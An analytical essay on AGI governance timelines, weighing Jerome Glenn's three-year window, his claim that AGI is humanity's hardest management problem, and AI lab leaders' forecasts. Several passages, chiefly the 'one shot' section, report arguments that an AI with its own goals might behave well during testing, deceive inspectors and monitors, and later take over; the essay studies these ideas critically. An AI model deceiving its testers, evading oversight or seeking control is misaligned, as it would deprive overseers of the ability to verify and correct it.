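# Is there a three-year window for getting the transition to AGI right?

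## What the three-year claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build it, experts disagree about how soon they will succeed, and no international agreement deals with it specifically. In November 2025 Jerome Glenn, chief executive of the Millennium Project, a think tank that surveys experts around the world about the future, set out what the UN and national parliaments should do to govern AGI in a set of slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*. "We should get all this done in three years", he wrote.

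"All this" is best read as a working UN agency and working national licensing systems by the end of the three years. Just above the sentence containing that phrase, Glenn asks his audience to write to their president or foreign minister for a UN General Assembly session on AGI "leading to an International AGI Agency", and to write to parliamentary leaders so that they "begin work on" national licensing systems. Taken literally, these requests might require only one UN session and the start of work on draft laws. But Glenn almost certainly means more than that, because Glenn (2026), an essay from January 2026, says that licensing systems and a UN agency "have to be in place before AGI is released on the Internet".

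Below the deadline on the slide, Glenn quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, as saying "This may be impossible… but we have to try". He adds that this is the only moral position. Forecasts don't usually come with comments like these. The three years are a target for the work, and Glenn accepts that the world may miss it.

### What the UN panel asked for

The programme behind the slide comes from an expert panel that Glenn chaired. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, which consists of former Assembly presidents, called for the panel at its 2024 meeting in Seoul. The members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to warn about the technology, and Lan Xue from China, all of them serving in a personal capacity. They delivered their report in April 2025, and the Millennium Project announced its release on 28 May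 in The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The futurist David Wood reprinted long extracts on his blog, dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*. The panel wanted a General Assembly session devoted to AGI, which would consider four things:

- A global AGI observatory, to track research and development and give member states early warning. It would draw on the UN's new scientific panel on AI.
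- An international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI. In his slides Glenn adds that certifiers would have to verify that a system is aligned with human values, under control and non-deceptive.
- A UN framework convention, meaning a treaty that fixes shared objectives first and leaves the details to later protocols. It would sort AGI work into tiers of risk, with licensing or joint research facilities for the riskier tiers, and set red lines that developers may not cross.
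- A feasibility study for a UN agency, ideally on a fast track. The panel mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model, with the warning that AGI is far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

A willing UN secretariat could probably start an observatory without much new law. Certification would be much harder because it needs tests that can distinguish a safe system from a deceptive one, and the panel itself holds that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. Certification would therefore depend partly on scientific progress, which diplomats cannot speed up.

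The fourth request is also more modest than the slide, because the panel asked only for a study of whether an agency is feasible. On Glenn's timeline, the session, the study and then the creation of the agency all have to happen within three years. National licensing comes from the Millennium Project's own earlier campaign. Its June 2024 briefing sheet, *AGI Background* (2024), called for draft legislation to authorise a licensing system in the United States, with the federal standards institute, NIST, preparing simulations to test an AGI's safety before anyone could get a licence.

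Progress since then has been slow. When Glenn briefed the Council of Presidents again in May 2026, six months into the three years, he still listed the special session as a proposal for member states to take up. His slides, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), also quote Bengio as saying that the UN's scientific panel has no working group on AGI and that most of its members worry more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power.

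### How the figures moved

A few years earlier, Glenn thought there was much more time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, written no earlier than December 2022, he estimated that it might take "ten, twenty, or more years" to ratify an AGI treaty and set up a global system to enforce it. He reported that some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty years. Because the two estimates matched, he concluded that the work should begin as soon as possible. He was less hurried about the conditions that developers should build into AGI from the start, writing that since AGI would likely take ten more years, "there is time to create the list and revisit it many times". The paper also mentions that some experts expected AGI before the end of the decade, but Glenn did not plan around their estimates.

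The June 2024 briefing sheet says AGI could emerge "within this decade". The Millennium Project's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* publicised an open letter with 230 signatories, which warned that many versions of unregulated AGI could be on the Internet within the decade. The mandate that the Council of Presidents wrote in Seoul gave a shorter range, stating that many AGI experts believed AGI could come within one to five years. The expert panel was more cautious. The Dutch edition of its report, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), records that the members disagreed about timing and agreed only that AGI might well arrive within the decade. Because this is a claim about what is possible, someone who thinks AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2030 could agree with it.

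Glenn's fullest argument for haste is *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, a 2025 essay for a journal of international relations. Glenn writes that many experts think AGI could arrive within five years, while licensing systems and a UN agency "might take years to create and implement". If governments work in their usual way, many forms of AGI may already be spreading through the Internet by the time the rules are ready, and the rules will then be irrelevant. Glenn concludes that politicians must move faster than they ever have. The number three appears once, when Glenn cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for a "San Francisco Consensus" that AGI is three to five years away. Glenn does not connect this forecast to the three-year deadline, though the deadline could have come from aiming to finish before the low end of Schmidt's range.

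In the same month as the three-year slide, Glenn wrote in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that people will meet an intelligence greater than their own "possibly within five to ten years". The article is about AGI, but his description of that intelligence would fit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field) at least as well. In May 2026 he estimated that an AGI able to rewrite its own code and improve itself was two to five years away.

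Turning these intervals into calendar years makes them easier to compare. The first row assumes that the undated paper is from early 2023.

| Statement | What arrives | Interval | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn, paper, about early 2023 | AGI ("some experts") | 10 to 20 years | 2033 to 2043 |
| Seoul mandate, 2024, in dw2 | AGI ("many AGI experts") | 1 to 5 years | 2025 to 2029 |
| Glenn, essay, 2025 | AGI ("many AGI experts") | within 5 years | by 2030 |
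| Club of Rome article, November 2025 | an intelligence greater than humanity's | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Glenn, slides, May 2026 | self-improving AGI | 2 to 5 years | 2028 to 2031 |

The top and bottom rows are comparable because in the early paper Glenn also defined AGI as a system that keeps rewriting its code to become more intelligent. Between the two, the near end of the range moved about five years closer and the far end about twelve. Treating the table as one forecaster's updates would be a mistake, because the rows in between do not show a steady trend and Glenn is mostly reporting other people's expectations.

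Over the same period he never published a new estimate of how long the governance work takes. "Ten, twenty, or more years" became "years". This suggests that he based the three-year figure on how much time was left rather than how long the work would take. By his own earlier estimate, the treaty would take at least ten years, more than three times the deadline. There may be good reasons to think that governments can go faster now, but the slide contains none.

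His other writings on the subject don't supply them either. The January 2026 essay uses the phrase "final countdown" but gives no length for it. The May 2026 slides drop the three-year target. According to *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026), an account of an interview that Glenn recorded in July, he argues that signs of superintelligence are already appearing and that the window for action is small and may be closing rapidly, but he again gives no number. The three-year figure is therefore a single line on a single slide. A target can be sensible without a derivation, but the evidence for or against this one has to come from elsewhere.

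### Three things the claim could mean

People who hear "three years" can take it in at least three ways, and different evidence bears on each.

One claim is that AGI will exist in about three years. Whether that is true depends heavily on how AGI is defined. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn divides AGI into stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and he notes that some people say it is already here. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively, with each version building a better one, and without regulation people might be unable to turn it off. Later AGI is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control. The UN panel defined AGI much as Glenn defines the early stage, while the former presidents who commissioned the panel described something closer to the middle stage, a system that can learn, edit its code and act autonomously.

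Companies also define AGI differently. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, whereas Google's requires the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. A forecast of "AGI by 2029" could be out of date under one definition and rash under another, so it means little unless the forecaster defines AGI.

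The window can also mean the time between now and a closing date, after which human decisions can no longer much change how the transition goes. Glenn's essays imply that this date is the release of AGI on the Internet, after which he expects regulation to be useless. The panel had a slower process in mind, in which self-improving systems become part of the infrastructure that everyone depends on, and there may then be "no way to return to a state of reliable human oversight". Glenn's May 2026 slides also include a list from the head of Microsoft AI, according to which people should shut down a system once it can do four things without human involvement: improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. One could use that list to mark the approach of the closing date, since people can check each item.

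The window may close before or after AGI arrives. If the first AGI runs only in a few data centres whose owners can still switch it off, a licensing law passed a year later could do a lot of good. But competition between states might become so intense before anyone builds AGI that no major power will sign a treaty. Glenn acknowledged in his early paper that little is known about the interval after AGI, and that superintelligence could follow "almost immediately, or years, or never". Different decisions will also lose their effect at different times, so a single closing date is a simplification.

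Public statements often don't distinguish between when AGI will arrive and when the window for preparing will close. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, predicted AGI in four years or sooner and added that society has only a few years left to prepare, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The second claim follows from the first only if preparing after AGI arrives is worth much less than preparing before, which may be true but needs a separate argument.

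The remaining meaning, and the closest to what Glenn wrote, is that governments can, and must, put the necessary laws, treaties, agencies and technical safeguards in place within three years. Whether they must depends on the closing date, and whether they can depends on lead time, which is how long each measure takes to go from proposal to working order. Lead time has already begun for some of Glenn's items, since in 2024 the open letter asked for the special session. Lead times add up when one step has to wait for another. For example, an assembly session might order a feasibility study, which then recommends an agency, which states must then fund and staff. National licensing can go ahead in parallel.

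### The test

Let W be the length of the window and L the lead time. The three-year estimate is sound if W is probably near three years. The plan is sound if L is probably shorter than W, that is, if P(L < W) is greater than one half. That is a low threshold when failure may be irreversible, and a cautious government would want a much higher probability, but a plan that doesn't meet even this threshold has a serious problem.

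The plan can fail even if the three-year estimate is right, and succeed even if it is wrong, as some invented numbers show. If the window is exactly three years and the machinery takes six, Glenn has the date right but the plan fails. If windows of one, six and twelve years are equally likely and the machinery takes three, the estimate is poor, because none of those windows is close to three years, but the plan succeeds in two cases out of three. If the machinery takes eight years instead, the plan succeeds in only one. Evidence that AGI is near doesn't by itself support the plan. If anything, it counts against it, because a shorter window makes the machinery less likely to be ready in time.

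W and L also influence each other. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work and oversight can keep up, lengthens the window. A frightening accident might shorten the lead time by making governments hurry. A race between states could shorten the window by speeding up development and lengthen the lead time by slowing diplomacy. So it is not enough to subtract the average lead time for a treaty from an average AGI forecast.

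Another question is when the three years start. A fixed window ends on a set date, while a rolling window keeps moving later because people restate it at the same length each year. The three years end in November 2028 if they are counted from Glenn's slide, and eleven of the thirty-six months have already passed. They end in late 2029 if they are counted from October 2026.

The one-year difference matters because only a fixed window can be clearly shown to be wrong. If November 2028 comes and there is no agency, the plan has failed. If people are still steering the transition well after that date, the window was longer than three years. A rolling window can't be tested this way because its closing date keeps moving. New evidence can justify a later closing date, but anyone who restates the window's length should name that evidence. The Millennium Project's language has so far been closer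 to the rolling kind. In 2024 it was calling the window for governance "short", according to the University of Turku's *Millennium Project*. In November 2025 the announcement of Glenn's book, in SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), called it "narrow", and by September 2026 it was described as small and perhaps closing rapidly.

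November 2028 is therefore the more useful date to test the claim against. By Glenn's own figures, self-improving AGI could arrive six months before that deadline for having the agency and the licences in place, since the range he gave in May 2026 begins in May 2028.

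## Is managing AGI the hardest management problem humanity has faced?

In his 2025 essay, Glenn also wrote, "Governing AGI is the most complex, difficult management problem humanity has ever faced". He has not always put it so firmly. In *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), The Millennium Project wrote that this "could be the most difficult management question", and its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) still had "could be" that April. Two months later Glenn said "is" at a roundtable in Finland, which Heinonen, Viitamäki and colleagues (2024) published as *On Futures of Work, AI, and Narratives*. He kept to "is" until at least January 2026. That August, The Millennium Project (2026) used "may be" in a press release announcing a new report.

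No published finding seems to explain the change from "could be" to "is". For the April 2024 report, 229 people rated possible rules and five models of global governance, but none of the twelve questions was about how AGI compares with other problems. "Hardest" is Glenn's own judgement, so it has to be assessed on the reasons he gives.

### Glenn's reasons

His main reason is that AGI could act on its own. He argues that technological risks used to come mostly from people misusing technology, whereas AGI could also cause harm that no person intended. A nuclear inspector has to watch for operators who cheat or make mistakes, but an AGI inspector would also have to assess a system that might be better than the inspector at finding gaps in the rules.

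AGI could also change after the inspection. "Uranium cannot re-write its own atomic code", Glenn writes, adding that people understand how nuclear reactions occur. If a system can rewrite itself, a certificate covers only the version that the inspectors tested. One proposal was to build software into every AGI to audit it continuously. Only 29% of The Millennium Project's participants rated this idea 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 70% for an off-switch. One participant pointed out that built-in auditing does little about people who ignore the treaty.

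The race to build AGI makes the problem harder. A company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals feels a duty to reach AGI first. When the rivals think the same about themselves, they all cut corners. As an invented example, suppose four companies each believe that the chance of disaster is 10% if they win and 20% if anyone else does. Joining the race gives a company a one-in-four chance of winning, which it believes lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the extra haste from one more competitor adds only 2 points, all four will join, and together they add 8. Even if one of them really is that much safer, its chance of winning offsets only 2.5 of those points, so everyone is worse off. Glenn thinks the same logic applies to armed forces.

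The remaining reasons concern the stakes. Glenn's UN panel warned that a loss of human oversight might be permanent. It also counted the loss of AGI's benefits, such as cures for cancer and an end to poverty, among its six catastrophic risks, as Glenn's slides show, so refusing to build AGI would be harmful too. The rules would have to cover every major developer, because one uncontrolled AGI could harm people everywhere. Effective enforcement might require extraordinary powers, potentially including military ones, according to University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*.

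Other problems share most of these features. Nuclear weapons also started a race and could do permanent damage, and climate policy also depends on persuading almost everyone to give up something valuable. The new feature is that the technology might act for itself and alter itself. Glenn's claim depends on AGI having all of these features at once.

### Comparison with four other problems

The table below compares AGI with nuclear weapons, ozone depletion, climate change and pandemics. The entries are rough judgements.

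| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone depletion | Climate change | Pandemics | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nine armed states, and others that could build weapons | Few producers of the harmful gases, many users | Almost every state, company and household | Every state, since an outbreak can start anywhere | Perhaps a dozen leading developers, mostly American or Chinese |
| Ease of verification | Good for tests and declared material, poor for hidden warheads | Good, because instruments can detect the gases in the air | Fairly good for fossil fuels, worse for land use | Poor at first, and states can hide outbreaks | Fair for large data centres, poor for what a model will do |
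| Speed of change | Years to build an arsenal, minutes to use it | Decades | Decades | Weeks | Months, perhaps less if AI improves itself |
| Reversibility | States can cut arsenals but can't undo a nuclear war | Mostly reversible over decades | Warming lasts for centuries | Outbreaks end, though the disease may stay | Good for many harms, perhaps none after loss of control |
| Scientific understanding | Very good | Good | Good on causes, weaker on local effects | Good on disease, poor on predicting the next outbreak | Poor |
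| Cost of restraint | Moderate, since states can keep nuclear power | Low once substitutes existed | High | Low for monitoring, very high for lockdowns | High, in lost benefits and fear of rivals |

A problem that is at least as hard as another on every row, and harder on some, is harder overall, however the rows are weighted. By this test, AGI is harder to manage than ozone depletion and probably harder than nuclear weapons, although a nuclear crisis can unfold in minutes. So Glenn's narrower claim, that AGI is far more complex to manage than nuclear energy, has good support.

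The claim about all of history doesn't pass the same test. Climate change and pandemics both involve far more actors than AGI, and pandemics can also spread within weeks. Someone who cares most about scientific understanding would probably rank AGI first. A diplomat who has to get almost two hundred governments to agree, and then to change how their citizens heat their homes, might reasonably choose climate change. Glenn himself points out that after decades of warnings there is still no international system able to reverse global warming.

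The small number of leading developers is an advantage. They depend on advanced chips that Nvidia and a few other companies design. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Climate policy has no comparable place to intervene. An agreement between the United States and China could also cover most frontier development. The Millennium Project's *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026) mentions that Glenn has spoken of quiet moves towards such an agreement.

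The survey behind the April 2024 report asked participants to rate five models. One would put the most powerful chips in a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, with equal access for every country in the treaty. In the survey, 42% of participants thought this would be highly or very highly effective. That was the second-lowest result, but the highest was only 51%.

This advantage will probably shrink. As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability, so more developers can reach it. A trained model is also a file, so a thief could copy it and run it on any sufficiently large set of chips. Enriched uranium can't be copied, a difference that Glenn's comparison leaves out. Copying may cause trouble sooner than self-rewriting code does.

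On the other hand, regulators can use AI to manage AI. Heinonen and colleagues record that Glenn argued in Finland that this was the only way to keep up, with many narrow systems helping to manage a general one. The top-ranked model in the 2024 survey works this way. This approach would help only if people could trust the narrow systems to notice when a more capable system was misleading them.

Glenn also takes hope from the Cold War, when many people thought nuclear war was inevitable but shared fear still led to agreements. Some survey participants were less hopeful, and asked why AGI regulation should work when the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation and the use of land mines, or to enforce pledges on greenhouse gases. The Cold War may also be a poor guide because states reached their nuclear agreements years after the first bombs, and they may not have that long to negotiate an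 AGI treaty.

### Objections to the claim

There is no scale for ranking management problems. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) treats AGI as a "wicked problem", a term that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used for social problems that people can neither define clearly nor solve once and for all. Two of their ten characteristics are that every wicked problem is essentially unique and that people can judge solutions only as better or worse. This makes it hard to rank AGI against other problems such as climate change, which would also qualify as wicked. One reply is that governments don't need an exact ranking, because if AGI is among the three or four hardest problems, it deserves far more staff and money than it has now.

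A more serious objection is that Glenn's comparison assumes the kind of AGI he is worried about. The Millennium Project's 2023 definition of AGI already included the two features that most distinguish AGI from uranium, acting autonomously and editing its own code. But a system could match people across most cognitive tasks without either feature. For example, a company might sell it as a service with fixed code and narrow permissions. Doker describes AGI as a hypothesis that may or may not come true.

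Members of the UN's scientific panel disagree about this too. In a message that Glenn quotes, Bengio says that ordinary academics, as well as industry-affiliated members, are resistant to the more hypothetical risks. He expects the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might plausibly follow. Glenn's own claim has become more cautious. In the 2025 essay he called it "inevitable" that humanity would lose control without regulation, but in the January 2026 version he called it "possible" (Glenn, 2026).

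Regulators sometimes have to prepare for things that don't exist yet. Doker calls AGI a hypothesis but thinks the best time to work out how to regulate it is before it arrives, because the chance to shape how society adopts it may be gone afterwards. This is a good reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that preparing will be harder than anything people have done before.

Much of managing AGI may also be ordinary regulation. The Millennium Project's list of possible rules includes liability laws, labels on AI output, surprise inspections and logs that work like flight recorders. In Finland, Glenn compared an AGI licence to a driving licence. People who see AI as a normal technology, which spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt, expect most of the work to be of this kind. Governments can regulate in steps and have started to. According to a United Nations briefing transcript, the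 scientific panel presented preliminary findings a week before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026.

Glenn's answer is that business as usual would take too long, which concerns time rather than difficulty. The licensing rule on the same list provides a better answer. Developers would have to prove that their AGI was safe before they could get a licence, but they lack reliable tests for this, as does the UN panel's certification scheme. Managing AGI therefore probably involves a lot of familiar work and a few tasks that may be unprecedented. Glenn's claim that it is the hardest management problem humanity has faced is more believable if it refers only to those few tasks.

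These tasks are so hard mainly because scientific understanding is poor. Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that people can control things they don't fully understand, and have grown food for millennia without knowing any biochemistry. That is true, but farmers had thousands of seasons to learn from, and one failed harvest didn't end farming. Whether people can learn from failures with AGI is a separate dispute.

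### Only one shot?

When The Millennium Project released its 2026 report, Glenn said of AGI's initial conditions, "If we get them wrong, there may be no second chance." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to take over. A system with its own goals might behave well during the tests because waiting would serve those goals better. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it is strong enough to take over, and if it does take over, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

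Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a passage quoted by The Millennium Project in 2023 that developers should release weaker versions first and learn from them, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. He added that OpenAI would change its approach if the downsides of releasing systems came to outweigh the upsides.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book critically in *More Was Possible*, also thinks gradual progress is a fairly strong reason to believe people might be fine. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she suggests the real disagreement is over whether gradual progress gives people more than one shot. The reply defines the "it" of the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. On that definition, failing with a weaker system doesn't use up the shot, but people who succeed with one could still fail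 with the superintelligence.

Gradual progress gives people more practice before the first system that could take over, but it doesn't make a failure of that system any easier to survive, and more such systems will follow. If each of twenty successive systems has a 2% chance of failing fatally, the chance of getting through all twenty is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If people learn enough from each system to halve the risk from the next, the chance is about 96%. The value of gradual progress therefore depends on how quickly people can reduce the risk from each new system. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who liked much of the book, expects that important changes will happen before superintelligence arrives and that they might alter the outcome.

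The argument can also matter without being certain. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything necessary will go right in a race to superintelligence, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill responds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a much stronger claim. He is right, but a 10% chance would be more than enough to justify strict safeguards.

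For most other harms, people would get more than one try. If AGI puts millions of people out of work, governments can raise benefits or change taxes once they see the damage. If criminals use it to attack a power grid, engineers can repair the grid and fix the weakness. The damage might be terrible, but people would still control the response. Of the six risks on the UN panel's list, only the two that involve losing human control clearly allow just one try. Weapons of mass destruction and the concentration of power are borderline, since a weapon could kill so many people that societies never recover, and a small group might keep its power for good.

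Rittel and Webber also called every solution to a wicked problem a "one-shot operation", but they meant that attempts have lasting consequences, which is a weaker claim than that the first attempt must succeed. A city that builds a motorway through the wrong neighbourhood can't restore it, but can still decide what to build next. With AGI, only the safeguards against losing control must work the first time, while rules on jobs and most misuse can improve with experience.

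### Why "hardest" doesn't support "three years"

If Glenn is right that people have never had to manage anything harder, preparing for AGI would take a long time. But the difficulty doesn't show when the window closes. If AGI were forty years away, it would be just as hard to verify that a system was safe or to get rival states to accept inspections, but nobody would be asking for a UN agency by 2028.

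Glenn has made almost the same claim about difficulty alongside quite different timelines. In 2023 it came with an estimate that AGI could arrive in less than ten years, and in April 2024 with the statement that many experts believed it could arrive in three to five. In the November 2025 Club of Rome article, Glenn said that people might meet an intelligence greater than their own within five to ten years.

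If AGI is hard to manage because there is so little time, it would be circular to use that difficulty as evidence that the window is short. Rapid self-improvement doesn't support a short window either, because it affects how quickly superintelligence might follow AGI, not when AGI will arrive.

The difficulty of managing AGI is a good reason to start early, as Glenn argues when he writes that "the sooner we start working on it, the better". It is also a reason to doubt that governments can finish in three years. If this is the hardest management problem in history, there is little reason to expect it to take less than the ten years that Glenn allowed for a treaty in his early paper for The Millennium Project.

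## What laboratory heads and leading scientists say about the time left

Glenn took most of his dates from other experts, and the ones quoted most often run the companies building AI. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind compared forecasts at Davos, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Hassabis spoke at Stanford in May, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, and published an essay in July, which NDTV reported. In October he gave The Wall Street Journal a shorter estimate, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

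In September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). In July Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed that the AI singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok in October and printed it in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). The table adds the Schmidt forecast that Glenn cited and a speech Altman gave in India.

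| Speaker and date | What is to happen | Time given | Interest in the matter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2025 | AGI | 3 to 5 years | Former head of Google, invests in technology | Glenn's 2025 essay |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI better than people at everything | 1 to 2 years, "maybe a little longer" | Runs Anthropic | World Economic Forum |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade | Leads AI work at Google, runs a drug-discovery company | World Economic Forum |
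| Altman, February 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | Possibly by the end of 2028 | Runs OpenAI | Speech at the India AI Impact Summit |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | AGI | 3 to 4 years | As in January | NDTV |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | AGI | "a few short years" | Also proposing a new standards body | NDTV |
| Altman, July 2026 | The singularity | Already here | Runs OpenAI | ABC News |
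| Amodei, September 2026 | "Critical levels of capability" | No date, but a slowdown could add a year or two | Runs Anthropic, which was about to sell shares | PBS News |
| Clark, October 2026 | The singularity | Already here | Co-founded Anthropic | Clark |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2 to 3 years | As in January | Tom's Guide |

### A few years until what?

Most of these intervals are short, but they lead up to different events. Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, which his July essay defines as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". At Davos he said he also included robotics. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein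 did in 1915.

Amodei sets about as high a bar, but he expects AI to reach it faster. He said at Davos that models good at coding and AI research would help build the next generation of models, which would speed up work on the generation after that. He thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Making chips and training models would still take time, but he found it hard to see the process lasting more than a few years.

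Hassabis agreed about coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In the natural sciences, checking one may require an experiment. He also thought that AI couldn't yet come up with new questions or theories, that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain, and that in some fields the loop might not close until AGI already existed. Amodei said their disagreement about dates came down to how quickly AI takes over the work of building AI. People can observe how quickly that happens.

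The word "singularity" adds to the confusion because people define it differently. Clark uses it for a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and he believes 2026 provided convincing evidence that this has begun. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he means the era around the arrival of AGI, and that people would look back on 2026 as its "foothills". Two people could therefore agree about what current systems can do, yet one could say the singularity is here while the other says AGI is years away.

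Few of the statements specify when decisions will stop mattering. Hassabis comes closest in his July essay, where he urges people to use "this precious window before AGI arrives". As in his May warning, he treats AGI's arrival as the closing date. Amodei said in September that if slowing down bought an extra year or two, and developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), the risk could fall greatly. He was describing time that a slowdown could add, not forecasting how much remains, and he treats the length of the window as something people can change.

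Forecasts that give the same number of years can still imply different dates. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years. Hassabis gave the same interval for AGI in October 2026, so his ends almost two years later. The Free Press Journal points out that agreement on a number doesn't make it right.

### Do the dates stay put?

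Hassabis and Amodei have both given dates often enough to show whether their forecasts are fixed or rolling.

In May 2023 Hassabis expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", according to Fortune (2023), a forecast too vague to test. Two years later he and Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that AGI would probably arrive around 2030, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). The next month he gave a range of five to ten years, according to Fortune (2025), and he repeated it in December 2025 and at Davos. At Stanford in May 2026 he said 2030, plus or minus a year. His October estimate implies late 2028 to late 2029.

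For most of that time his central date was close to 2030, so the interval shrank as the years passed, whereas a rolling window would have stayed the same length. He then moved the date a year or two earlier within five months. His statements were not always consistent, though. He gave two rather different figures within a month in 2025, and in a single session at Davos he gave both even odds by the end of the decade and "five to 10 years".

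Hassabis said in October, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." A good forecast includes every change the forecaster can foresee, so a forecaster who expects to move a date in a particular direction should already have moved it. Hassabis may therefore have been repeatedly surprised by real progress. He may instead have kept reacting too little to what he saw, in which case even two to three years might be too long. He may also have been caught up in the mood around him.

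Hassabis's stated reasons don't settle the question. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻, also cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. Isomorphic says its software is more than twice as accurate as its predecessor on the hardest problems, but the company had not yet started a human trial. Success at predicting how molecules bind would be weak evidence about AI that can do everything a brain can.

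Amodei's forecasts have been steadier. In 2007 he told a friend that the singularity would arrive by 2040, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. In January 2025 he estimated two to three years, which meant a date between January 2027 and January 2028. A year later he estimated one to two years, which gives the same dates, though he allowed for "maybe a little longer". In Paris in 2025 he had predicted AI at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and at Davos he thought this would not be far off.

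Amodei's forecast will therefore be easier to check than Hassabis's. If people are still clearly better than AI at many kinds of work in early 2028, Amodei will have been wrong, and this will be clear before Glenn's deadline of November 2028.

### What insiders can see

Laboratory heads are worth listening to mainly because they see models before the public does. They also know what their researchers are trying and how much computing power they have ordered. In January, for example, Amodei reported that some of his engineers no longer wrote any code themselves, which outsiders could only have guessed.

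Hassabis said at Stanford that the public waits only a few months to use almost everything the leading laboratories have. If that's right, insiders' private evidence is very useful for predicting the next year but much less useful for deciding whether AGI is three or ten years away. The longer forecast depends on whether progress continues and whether unsolved problems turn out to be hard, and nobody has seen that evidence yet. Insiders' advantage would grow if companies began keeping their strongest models to themselves for longer.

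### Reasons for discounting the testimony

The most obvious problem with these forecasts is that the people making them have money at stake. In November, before its share sale, Anthropic showed investors a 42-minute video in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be "relics of the past" in probably less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May. In December, Altman told an Amazon Web Services event that AI would speed up again in 2027, while OpenAI and Amazon Web Services announced products they would sell together, according to Business Standard's *AI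 progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

Hassabis has raised this concern about his own industry. At Stanford he said that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that there might be "ulterior motives" behind some of their messages, such as raising money. He ended Google's product show in May with the line about the foothills of the singularity, and Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* reports that his team debated whether to use it. He told Axios that he used "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments and economists act. Using a dramatic phrase is different from giving an earlier date than one believes, but it also makes listeners feel that there is less time.

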